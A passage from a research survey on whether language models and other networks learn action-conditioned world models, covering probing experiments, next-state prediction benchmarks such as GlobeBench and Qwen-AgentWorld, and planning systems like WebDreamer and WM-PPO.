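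Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the network's activations while it wrote a program, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. To check that the probes weren't working out the robot's state from a record of the instructions, they kept the activations and changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped left and right turns. The other gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They recalculated the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict it. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the originals.

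The table gives the combined accuracy for the three facts, in percent. The last two columns are for probes that predict the robot's situation one and two instructions ahead, with the original meanings.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
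| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Guess that nothing changes | 100 | – | – | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Every probe was less accurate with the new meanings, which supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the network had learned something about what the instructions do. When all the meanings changed, the two simpler probes lost 10 and 12 points, while the two-layer probe lost only six. A powerful probe can evidently do much of the work of interpreting the instructions itself.

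The experiment also comes close to measuring a prediction, because Jin and Rinard paired the activations that produce each instruction with the robot's situation after carrying it out. Even the probes in the "original meanings" column are therefore trained to read a situation that the text has not yet reached. There is little evidence that the model represents situations further ahead. For the situation one instruction later, guessing that nothing changes beats every probe. For two instructions later, only the two-layer probe beats the guess, by 1.7 points. The guess has an advantage, though, because unlike the probes, it starts from the true current situation.

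But all these probes predict the result of the instruction the network is about to choose. In the maze notation, they test for P(s′ | s) rather than P(s′ | s, a). Nobody tested what the activations encoded about the instructions the network rejected.

### Keeping only what the goal requires

A network that has to choose an action may not need the details that would let it predict the next state. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) illustrate this with boxes of objects in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*. If you record only how many objects each box has, you can answer questions about those numbers, but you can't predict the new numbers after somebody moves the key to Box C, because you don't know which box the key came from.

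Li, Cao and Cheung borrowed a ranking of state summaries from reinforcement learning. The most detailed summary they considered keeps everything needed to predict the next state and the reward for each action. A coarser one keeps only the long-run value of each action, like the finished Q table in the maze. The coarsest keeps only the best action. They designed a task in which the three summaries differ. The model controls an agent in front of a row of containers and has to move objects one at a time until they match a target arrangement.

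With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B and Mistral succeeded at the task in only 3% and 2% of cases. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, they succeeded in 88% and 92%. In models that did well, probes on the latest token's activations could recover the next object to handle and the direction to go in, but mostly not the locations of all the other objects. A Phi-3 model that had some success without fine-tuning showed the same tendency less strongly. Probes could still recover the objects' locations almost perfectly from the activations for each object's name earlier in the text. The models hadn't brought this information together at the point where they chose an action, much as CodeLlama didn't collect the contents of boxes that nobody had asked about.

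This weakens the case that the Othello board encoding is a general world model. Li, Cao and Cheung note that most of an Othello board can be worked out from the full list of legal moves, so a network that only needed to predict legal moves would still have to encode nearly the whole board. The calculation is not simple, which meets one requirement of the previous section's definition of a world model, but probing the board still can't separate information kept for choosing moves from information kept for predicting positions. On the other hand, the fine-tuned models had trained on sequences of actions, which reward a good policy, while pretraining on text that also reports outcomes does more to favor keeping the details.

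### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows that a network predicts the results of several possible actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. An experiment to show this would have four steps. It could use an agent in a grid, one cell below its goal, with an open corridor to its left.

1. *Hold the state fixed and vary the action.* Give the network the same grid each time and have it consider moving up, then moving left.
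2. *Read the predicted result.* Before any text mentions the outcome, use a probe to find the next position that the network expects for each move. The probe has to beat the guess that nothing changes, and controls like Jin and Rinard's have to show that the probe isn't applying the rules itself.
3. *Edit one prediction.* Change the expected result of moving up from "at the goal" to "blocked by a wall", and leave the encoding of the current grid alone.
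4. *Observe the choice.* A network that plans with its predictions should now go left. An unrelated edit of the same size should make no difference.

The third step must leave the encoded current state unchanged because, as in the Othello edits, changing that state can change the model's choice even if the model makes no prediction. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes such an edit in models that solve a Rubik's cube. The experiment replaced the encoded cube state with a different one and tested whether the model then chose a good move for the new state. This worked more often in models explicitly trained to predict the cube's state. But the edit changed the encoding of the present state, not the predicted result of a move.

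*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to the second step. It studies models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Earlier probes of these models looked for current quantities, such as position. The paper defines an action-conditioned probe, which takes the model's activations and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the quantity after those actions. However, the probe might do the predicting itself. If the activations encode the height of the robot's gripper and the candidate action raises it by 5 cm, the probe only has to add the two numbers. Success would show that the model encodes enough about the present to make a prediction possible, but not that the model makes the prediction.

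*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. This setting would suit the whole experiment because the grid has 142 possible states and the researchers could calculate the result of every move. Their probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before the model reasoned, but only 60.8% afterward. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning gave limited control over its next move. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway, so even a correct prediction need not affect the choice. To estimate how much the model valued each move, the researchers used the true next state from the rules of the grid, and they did not test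 whether the model had predicted it.

Other studies have found future actions, rather than future states, represented in a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on the same model's activations predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time and its next five moves 7% of the time, where guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program and not a language model, represents good moves later in the game, and that its choice of move depends on them in certain positions. A good later move depends on the position that the earlier moves lead to, so Leela may well compute something about that position, but the results could also be explained by it having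 learned which moves tend to follow which.

A negative result from the four-step experiment would be hard to interpret. A network might predict outcomes in a form that no probe recognizes, as MuZero does, or it might learn the value of each action directly and never represent the next state. In a model that reasons in writing, the prediction may be in the text, where researchers can read and change it without a probe. Okcu and colleagues moved part of the reasoning from one decision into another and found that the model's choice followed the transplanted text. But that text included the earlier decision's preference for an action as well as any prediction, so changing only the sentence that predicts the outcome would be a cleaner test.

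## Tests of next-state prediction

A network's written output may show evidence of a transition model even if nobody can find one in its activations. To test for this, a researcher can describe a state and an action, ask the network for the next state, and compare its answer with the result of taking the same action in a simulator, such as a text game or a computer terminal. This directly tests the second of the five conditions, action-conditioned prediction, because the question includes an action and the answer is a state. The method also works on commercial models whose activations are not public.

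### What a good test needs

A model can score well on a badly designed test without having a transition model. A good test has four features:

- *Several actions from the same state.* If the test includes only the move that a skilled player made in each state, a model can ignore the action and predict what usually comes next, like the watcher in the maze.
- *Separate scores for steps that change the state and steps that don't.* If 70% of the actions in a game have no effect, a model that always repeats the current state scores 70%.
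- *Unusual actions.* Most records show sensible behavior, but a planner also has to know what a bad move would do.
- *Long rollouts.* A simulator that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Some researchers test the reverse of next-state prediction, called inverse dynamics. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes a test that shows a model the first and last states and has it choose the action that connects them from a list. Even the strongest models scored well below people. A model could be good at inverse dynamics and still predict the results of actions badly.

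### Early results from text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, used 31 text games to build a test with the first two features. At each point along a winning playthrough, they recorded the result of every valid action. For each verb, they kept up to ten steps that changed the state and up to ten that didn't, 2,954 in total. GPT-4 received the current state as a list of objects and their properties, and had to write the complete next state.

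They separated an action's direct effect from the effects that the game's rules add afterward. If you turn on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the further effect is that water fills the cup in the sink. The table gives the percentage of next states that GPT-4 predicted correctly.

| | Direct effect | Further effects | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| State changes, game rules in the prompt | 77.1 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
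| State changes, no rules | 70.8 | 24.4 | 54.1 |
| State stays the same, game rules in the prompt | 77.5 | 73.8 | 63.5 |
| State stays the same, no rules | 65.3 | 73.0 | 56.6 |

The second row is the best evidence of what GPT-4 had learned in training. Without rules, and with at most a couple of examples from a different game, GPT-4 predicted 70.8% of the changes that an action caused directly. It was much worse at predicting changes that happen without anyone acting. Most of its errors involved properties, such as temperature, that take arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge to predict.

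Wang and colleagues also tried the task themselves on five games where GPT-4 had done badly. They averaged 80% accuracy and GPT-4 about 50%, but they had chosen the steps so that GPT-4 would fail on roughly half. They calculated that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would still be right after ten steps less than 1% of the time, and concluded that GPT-4 was not a reliable simulator.

Later work on the same games shows why the two kinds of step need separate scores. *RLVR-World* (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for each correct prediction. The reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7% on steps that left the state unchanged and by 8.9% on steps that changed it. The model mostly got better at recognizing when the state would not change, which a single average would have hidden.

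### Prompted models and fine-tuned models

*From Word to World*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed comparison of what models can predict before and after special training. It used five text environments. At each step, the model received the real history up to that point and the agent's next action, and had to predict the environment's reply and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

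The researchers tested seven commercial models by prompting them, first with instructions alone and then with three examples. They also fine-tuned two small open models on transitions recorded from 40,000 episodes for each of the first three environments in the table, 70,000 episodes for WebShop and 160,000 single calls for StableToolBench. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for two of the prompted models and one of the fine-tuned ones.

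| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, instructions only | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 35.1 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 9.2 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
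| WebShop (an online shop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The column for GPT-5 without examples can't be a good measure of what the model had learned about the world. Three examples raised its score on science experiments from 13% to 49%, which is too few to teach it how a laboratory works. They probably showed it how the environment words its replies. The zeros in the last row have a similar explanation, because a tool can return the same information in many forms, so a prediction will almost never match the actual output word for word.

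The prompted scores are not a clean measure of what pretraining teaches, for three reasons. First, the prompted models had also been through instruction training and reinforcement learning, so their ability to predict may not all come from pretraining. Second, all five environments are public, and some of their transcripts may have been in the training text. Third, in the household and science environments, Li, Wang and colleagues put a full description of the starting state in the prompt, including the contents of closed cabinets. When the agent opens cabinet 3, the model can read in the prompt that the mug is inside, though it still has to keep track of what the agent has moved, heated or cooled since the start.

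Even so, Claude got most of the household and science replies exactly right with no examples from the environment. This is good evidence that it has some general knowledge of what actions do, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from pretraining.

The fine-tuned models started as base models and were then trained on thousands of episodes from the environment they were tested on. Their scores show that a network can learn P(s′ | s, a) from text that records both actions and outcomes, as the division of the loss into action tokens and outcome tokens implies. In the first three environments, accuracy stopped improving much after about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. Measuring what pretraining contributed would require training a copy with random starting weights on the same episodes.

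### From one step to a whole episode

Li, Wang and colleagues tested rollouts by having agents carry out entire tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, which based each prediction on its earlier ones. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives success rates averaged over seven agents. The last column is the replay success rate divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start.

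| Environment | Real environment | Simulator | Simulator actions replayed in the real environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

A ratio near 1 shows that plans made in the simulator usually work, but some predicted states could still be wrong. For example, the simulator could get several rooms wrong without affecting the task.

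Some errors were much larger than the averages indicate. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded at every task according to the simulator, but only 69% of its plans worked when replayed. WebShop was hard because the simulator had to invent search results. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The simulator was also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o, which produced all of its training records. In a SciWorld experiment where the simulator was trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes, the ratio was only 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that more often takes pointless actions. When the researchers replaced these episodes with 1,000 from each of four agents, the ratio rose to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

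The predictions also helped agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the episode, so agents simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. More checks didn't reliably help, and with up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 25.6%. In another experiment, an agent trained on 1,000 simulated SciWorld episodes did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real episodes. In both cases a separate, fine-tuned network made the predictions, so these results aren't evidence that the agents had a transition model of their own.

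### Do the answers fit together?

A model can give many correct answers that don't describe any single world. To test for this, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked at which sequences of actions a model treats as possible. Their method rests on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If two states are really different, some sequence of actions is possible from one of them and impossible from the other. This gives two tests:

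1. *Compression.* If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
2. *Distinction.* If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other, and it should be the right one.

Suppose a one-way street runs east through intersections A and B and ends at a third, C. A taxi starts at A, and at each step it can wait or, unless it is at C, go east. The correct rule is that it can go east only twice in total. A model might instead follow a slightly different rule, which forbids going east only when the last two moves were both east.

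On trips where nobody waits, this model is always right. It allows east at A, allows it at B after one move, and forbids it at C after two. But it fails the compression test on the sequences "east, east" and "east, wait, east", which both end at C. It correctly forbids going east after the first but allows it after the second, because one of the last two moves was a wait.

The distinction test compares "wait, wait", which leaves the taxi at A, with "east, wait", which leaves it at B. East and wait are both possible at A and at B, so the model's next prediction is correct in both cases. The only two-move continuation that separates the states is "east, east", which is possible from A but not from B. The model allows it from both, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. The model would still get a perfect score if it were trained on trips without waits and tested on more such trips.

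Checking whether each predicted move is legal can be a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### The taxi study

They then ran the tests on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, and the networks were trained only to predict the next token. One network trained on shortest routes, one on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and one on random walks.

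The table gives the results in percent. The compression column is the share of cases in which the network allowed the same continuations after two sequences that reached the same state (in this study, the same intersection and destination). The distinction column covers continuations that are valid from one state but not another, and gives the share that the network also allowed only from the first state. The last four columns give the share of routes that were still valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

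| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

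The first network appeared to have a map of Manhattan when judged by its next turns and by the probe. It also found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But it failed both of the new tests and handled detours poorly. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with 1% of turns replaced, roughly a third of routes would include at least one forced turn, which is about the share that failed.

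The low scores on the two tests may be partly due to the network's preference for short routes. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and a network trained on shortest routes may give less than that to a legal but wasteful turn. The detour results don't have this problem, because any valid route to the destination counted as a success.

The network trained on random walks did far better. It had more data, with 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered lengths had 1.7 billion tokens and was no better than the first. The likelier reason is that random walks include many different turns at each intersection, whereas shortest routes include only the sensible ones, a problem the watcher in the maze also had.

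Even the best network didn't have a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues used an algorithm to reconstruct the streets implied by its routes, and found streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

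"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" found the same pattern in language models that solved puzzles about how three people are seated. When the clues determined the full arrangement, GPT-4 was right every time. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Still, the result shows that the problem is not limited to small networks trained on street directions.

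### Orbits without gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the law behind the data. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

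They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance at all. A simpler predictor given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law from every sample.

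A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have been unable to infer the mass in Newton's formula from the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

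The study is weaker evidence about Sutton's kind of world model than it may seem. Planets take no actions, so the network learned to predict the next state from the current state alone, P(s′ | s), like the orrery in Andreas's ranking. It did this very well. Sutton's definition doesn't require a compact law, and Dyna's lookup table doesn't contain one. The study is relevant to actions that the training data doesn't cover. Predicting what would happen if you pushed a planet would require something like the relation between force and motion, and accurate orbit predictions give no reason to think that the network has learned it.

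In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to write out the board. The boards were often wrong, but they tended to have the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to have kept the information needed to predict the next move, as MuZero does with its hidden state.

### Current models

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure newer models on a wider range of tasks. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team collected 2,170 steps that AI agents had taken in real software, including terminals, web browsers and phones, along with the software's replies. The tested model predicted the reply to each step, and another language model compared the prediction with the real reply and graded it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The grades run from 0 to 100 and are not percentages of correct answers.

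GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. The team's own larger model scored 58.7 after being trained specifically to predict replies to agents' actions, up from 54.7, and the same training raised a smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 70 on calls to software tools but only 37 on web searches, where the right answer depends on what happens to be on the web. The agents that took the actions were among the best available, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well models predict the results of unusual actions.

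The newest and strictest test is *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 20 models 1,632 histories, each ending in an action, and compared the result they predicted with the result of executing the action. A prediction passed only if every detail that mattered was right. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 49.6% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. There were 631 items that no model passed. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which makes its own world model, but that model came 19th with 5.2%.

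Some scores need adjusting. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4% although it refused 675 items, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It was right on about 45% of the items it answered, though these may have been easier than the ones it refused.

The average pass rate across the 20 models depended on what the action changed:

- It was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and the model only had to predict the reply.
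- It was about 27% when the action changed only the objects it named.
- It was 5.1% when the action also changed something it didn't name. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.3% of these items, and the next best model 8.4%.

The last result mostly measures performance on long audits, which make up 945 of the 977 items in this group, so it differs from Wang and colleagues' finding about further effects despite looking similar. In a long audit, the final action requests a report that depends on hundreds of earlier turns, and one wrong value fails the whole report. Among the 14 items that depend only on recent turns, the pass rate was about 40%.

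In one audit, models had to decide whether to allow requests based on a weighted vote. The weights came from a number that earlier turns had set or changed 49 times but never displayed. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number was 89 and correctly allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied all the later rules correctly, and denied the request. Grok's error was in tracking the state rather than in understanding what the actions do. Saban and colleagues read 22 items closely and found that accuracy in tracking the state was the main difference between the models.

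Each GlobeBench item covers one step after a true history, so the benchmark doesn't measure how errors build up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites experiments with agents that operate computers, in which models identified the next state fairly reliably but were much worse at planning a full procedure.

### What correct answers leave open

These tests show only a model's answers, which several kinds of process could produce. The model might remember a transcript, apply many local rules, or work through the changes in writing before it replies. Saban and colleagues ran the general-purpose models at high reasoning settings, so some successful predictions probably came from long written calculations. Any of these processes would meet Sutton's definition, but the process determines where the predictions will fail. For example, the Manhattan networks all gave legal next turns on ordinary routes,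 and their performance differed only on detours.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model uses the prediction when it acts. In the tests, researchers supply the action and ask for its result. An agent choosing its own action isn't asked this, and may respond to the situation out of habit without predicting the result. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's moves sometimes contradicted its correct reports.

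One could test whether a model uses its predictions to choose actions by asking it to predict the result of every available action and separately letting it choose one. If it often chose actions whose results it had predicted to be bad, it would not be using its predictions. Agreement between its choices and predictions would be harder to interpret, because a model could learn good habits from human writing and also learn to predict outcomes accurately, without either ability depending on the other.

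## Language models as simulators for planning and training

Engineers can make an agent's actions depend on a language model's predictions by writing a program around the model. The program lists a few possible actions, asks the model to predict the result of each, and takes the action whose predicted result looks best. Other systems use the predictions in training, as Dyna does in its hypothetical steps, so that the agent learns about actions it never took. In both cases bad predictions make the agent worse, so its success rate is indirect evidence of how good the predictions are, though the program around the model also affects that rate.

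### Searching through predicted states

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, argued that language models plan badly because they lack an internal world model, and then obtained one by prompting the same language model. They used LLaMA-33B, a pretrained model with no instruction training, with one prompt as a policy, which proposes actions in a given state, and with another as a transition model, which writes the next state given a state and an action. Hu and Shu point out that the model simulates the whole process without contact with any real environment.

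One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A state is a description of where the blocks are, and an action is an instruction such as picking up the orange block. A program builds a tree of predicted states by Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, and repeats four steps:

1. *Select.* Starting from the current state, the program moves down the tree. At each state it picks the action with the highest Q + w√(ln N / n), where Q is the action's estimated future reward, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the program has tried the action, and w is a constant.
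2. *Expand.* At the end of a branch, the model proposes several actions and predicts the state that each would lead to.
3. *Simulate.* The program continues from there with further predicted steps until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. *Back up.* The program uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

The square root in step 1 gives a higher score to actions that the program has rarely tried. Suppose w = 1 and the program has visited a state ten times. One action has Q = 0.6 after eight tries, and another has Q = 0.5 after two. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the program tries the second action again.

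In Blocksworld, the reward combines the probability the model gave to the action with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. The method solved an average of 64% of puzzles that take two, four or six steps. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out a series of actions without the states between them, failed almost completely. In one setting, LLaMA-33B with the search beat GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting by a third.

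LLaMA-33B had only been through pretraining, so this result is unusually clean evidence that pretraining can produce a transition model good enough to plan with. But Blocksworld has few rules, and the program handled much of the task. It generated the legal moves from the rules and compared each predicted state with the goal, help that chain-of-thought prompting did not have. Hao and colleagues also applied the method to math and logic problems, where an action is a subquestion or a choice of rule. Sutton had already made an exception for the consequences of mathematical steps, so those results bear less on his argument.

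### Simulating a click before making it

Unlike a program moving simulated blocks, an agent on a shopping site may not be able to undo an action such as placing an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a web agent called WebDreamer for this situation in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*. At each page, a language model proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant. A model then describes in a sentence or two how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o scores each description several times as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the program averages the scores. The agent takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process on the real page that appears.

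Gu and colleagues compared this with an agent that acts without looking ahead and with a tree search that tries real clicks. The search resets the website to go back, so it works only on VisualWebArena, which uses copies of websites. The other two benchmarks use live websites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Source of the predicted result | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
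|---|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | – | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | Real clicks | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o as the simulator, WebDreamer got most of the benefit of a tree search that uses real clicks, in much less time. On the shopping tasks, it took 179 seconds per task, compared with 786 for the tree search and 88 for the agent without look-ahead.

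The last row shows what training on transitions adds. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on 3.1 million recorded web actions. A program clicked, hovered and typed at random on pages from a large web crawl, favoring common actions, and saved a screenshot before and after each one. Qwen2-VL-72B then described each change, and the smaller model learned to predict the description. Because the actions were largely random, the data included the results of actions that a sensible user would rarely take. But the training data also included Qwen2-VL-72B's mistakes in describing the changes.

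Before this training, the small model was useless as a simulator on two of the three benchmarks. Afterward it nearly matched GPT-4o on the live sites, and with another 25,000 examples from the VisualWebArena sites it did better than GPT-4o on those sites. The numbers are small, though, and on Mind2Web-Live the training produced five more successes out of 104.

Gu and colleagues also found that looking one step ahead worked best. In a longer rollout, the model must choose an action based only on its own short description of the predicted page. After each real click, the agent receives the actual page, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry over to the next step. But the simulator's weights don't change, so it can make the same mistake on the next visit.

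### Training on what programs do

Source code mostly records actions without their outcomes. It contains the instruction to double x but rarely the values x takes when the program runs. An execution trace lists those values. If x starts at 3 and the program doubles it three times, the trace contains 6, 12 and 24.

*CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team. After ordinary pretraining, the team trained the model on a large number of traces, which are records that pair actions with the observations that followed. Some traces came from the Python interpreter and others from agents working in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The traces include the outcomes of actions, which this kind of text usually lacks. The team then used reinforcement learning on coding, math and software engineering tasks.

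The same network predicts outcomes and writes code. The team reports that the model can simulate Python code step by step, but it describes its work on using this ability for coding as "first steps". It also describes its results on whether simulation helps reasoning as early. The team released checkpoints saved after trace training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can use these to measure the effects of the later stages, but they would need a checkpoint from before trace training to measure the effect of the traces.

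### Learning from actions the agent didn't take

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests WM-PPO, the closest of these systems to Dyna, on household tasks (ALFWorld) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, or value function. Here the critic estimates the agent's chance of eventually completing the task from a given state. The policy, critic and world model all start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and each has its own small set of added weights while the original weights stay frozen.

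Before using predictions in training, Gao and colleagues measured how useful they were. They had a partly trained policy propose four actions at each step and compared different ways of choosing among them. The table gives success rates over 274 ALFWorld games.

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| Took a single proposal | 54.4% |
| Took the most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Best predicted result, simulator not trained on the game | 61.7% |
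| Best predicted result, simulator trained on the game | 66.4% |
| Best real result, from trying each action in a copy of the game | 70.4% |

Seeing the real outcomes of actions in advance improved on the majority vote by 13.5 points. Using a simulator with no training on the game gave a gain of 4.8 points, and training it on 48,000 transitions added 4.7. These gains have standard errors of two or three points, so the split is approximate. The trained simulator's remaining errors were mostly about things the agent hadn't seen. Its predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent already knew, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

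The full method uses predictions during training only:

1. In each state the policy proposes four actions and the agent takes the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success after each predicted observation.
4. Training raises the probability of the action with the best estimate and lowers the others. If one of the four proposals is best, it gets a weight of +3/4 and the others get −1/4 each.
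5. The transitions that really happened update the world model, and the real outcomes update the critic.

The program also checks the critic's comparisons by replaying part of an attempt, taking a different action, playing on to the end, and comparing the results of the two actions. It gives little or no weight to comparisons that have recently proved unreliable. In one science task, the agent had to focus on something non-living and put it in a box. The critics rated focusing on the air at 0.34 or less and going to the hallway at 0.54 or more. Air can't go in a box, and all 24 real continuations after focusing on it failed, while 19 of 24 after going to the hallway succeeded.

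With about the same number of real steps, ordinary PPO reached a success rate of 63.5% on ALFWorld and the full method 87.5%. On ScienceWorld the two rates were 39.3% and 52.9%. The full method needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours. In tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object, the policy put the object away before doing so 17% of the time, compared with 41% for ordinary PPO.

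Gao and colleagues' method performed worse without outcome correction. They compared a simpler version, which used the world model's predictions to train the policy but not the critic, with a variant of it that stopped updating the world model. The simpler version reached 88.4% and 47.2% on the two environments, and the variant with the frozen model reached 76.3% and 38.7%. On ScienceWorld, the variant did no better than ordinary PPO. As the policy improved, it reached states the frozen model had never trained on, and the model's predictions got worse. Late in training, the most confident comparisons were right 53% to 64% of the time with the frozen model and 88% to 93% with the updated one. These results come from a single run on each environment, but freezing the model lowered performance in both.

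There is weaker evidence that the agent needed to predict the next state rather than only the value of each action. Another variant learned the value of each action directly, like Sutton's Dyna-Q without its model, and reached 84.4% and 46.1%. That is only slightly worse than the simpler version, although the world model's most confident comparisons were more accurate. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier web agent, WMA, that did better when it scored the predicted next page than when it scored the click.

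They also tested PaW, another group's method, which adds a loss for predicting the next observation to the policy's own training. This is close to Patel's suggestion of training on everything the agent observes. PaW reached 85.4% on ALFWorld, far above ordinary PPO, but 35.6% on ScienceWorld, slightly below PPO. So in one of the two environments, learning to predict outcomes didn't help the same network choose better actions.

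### Predicting one's own proposal

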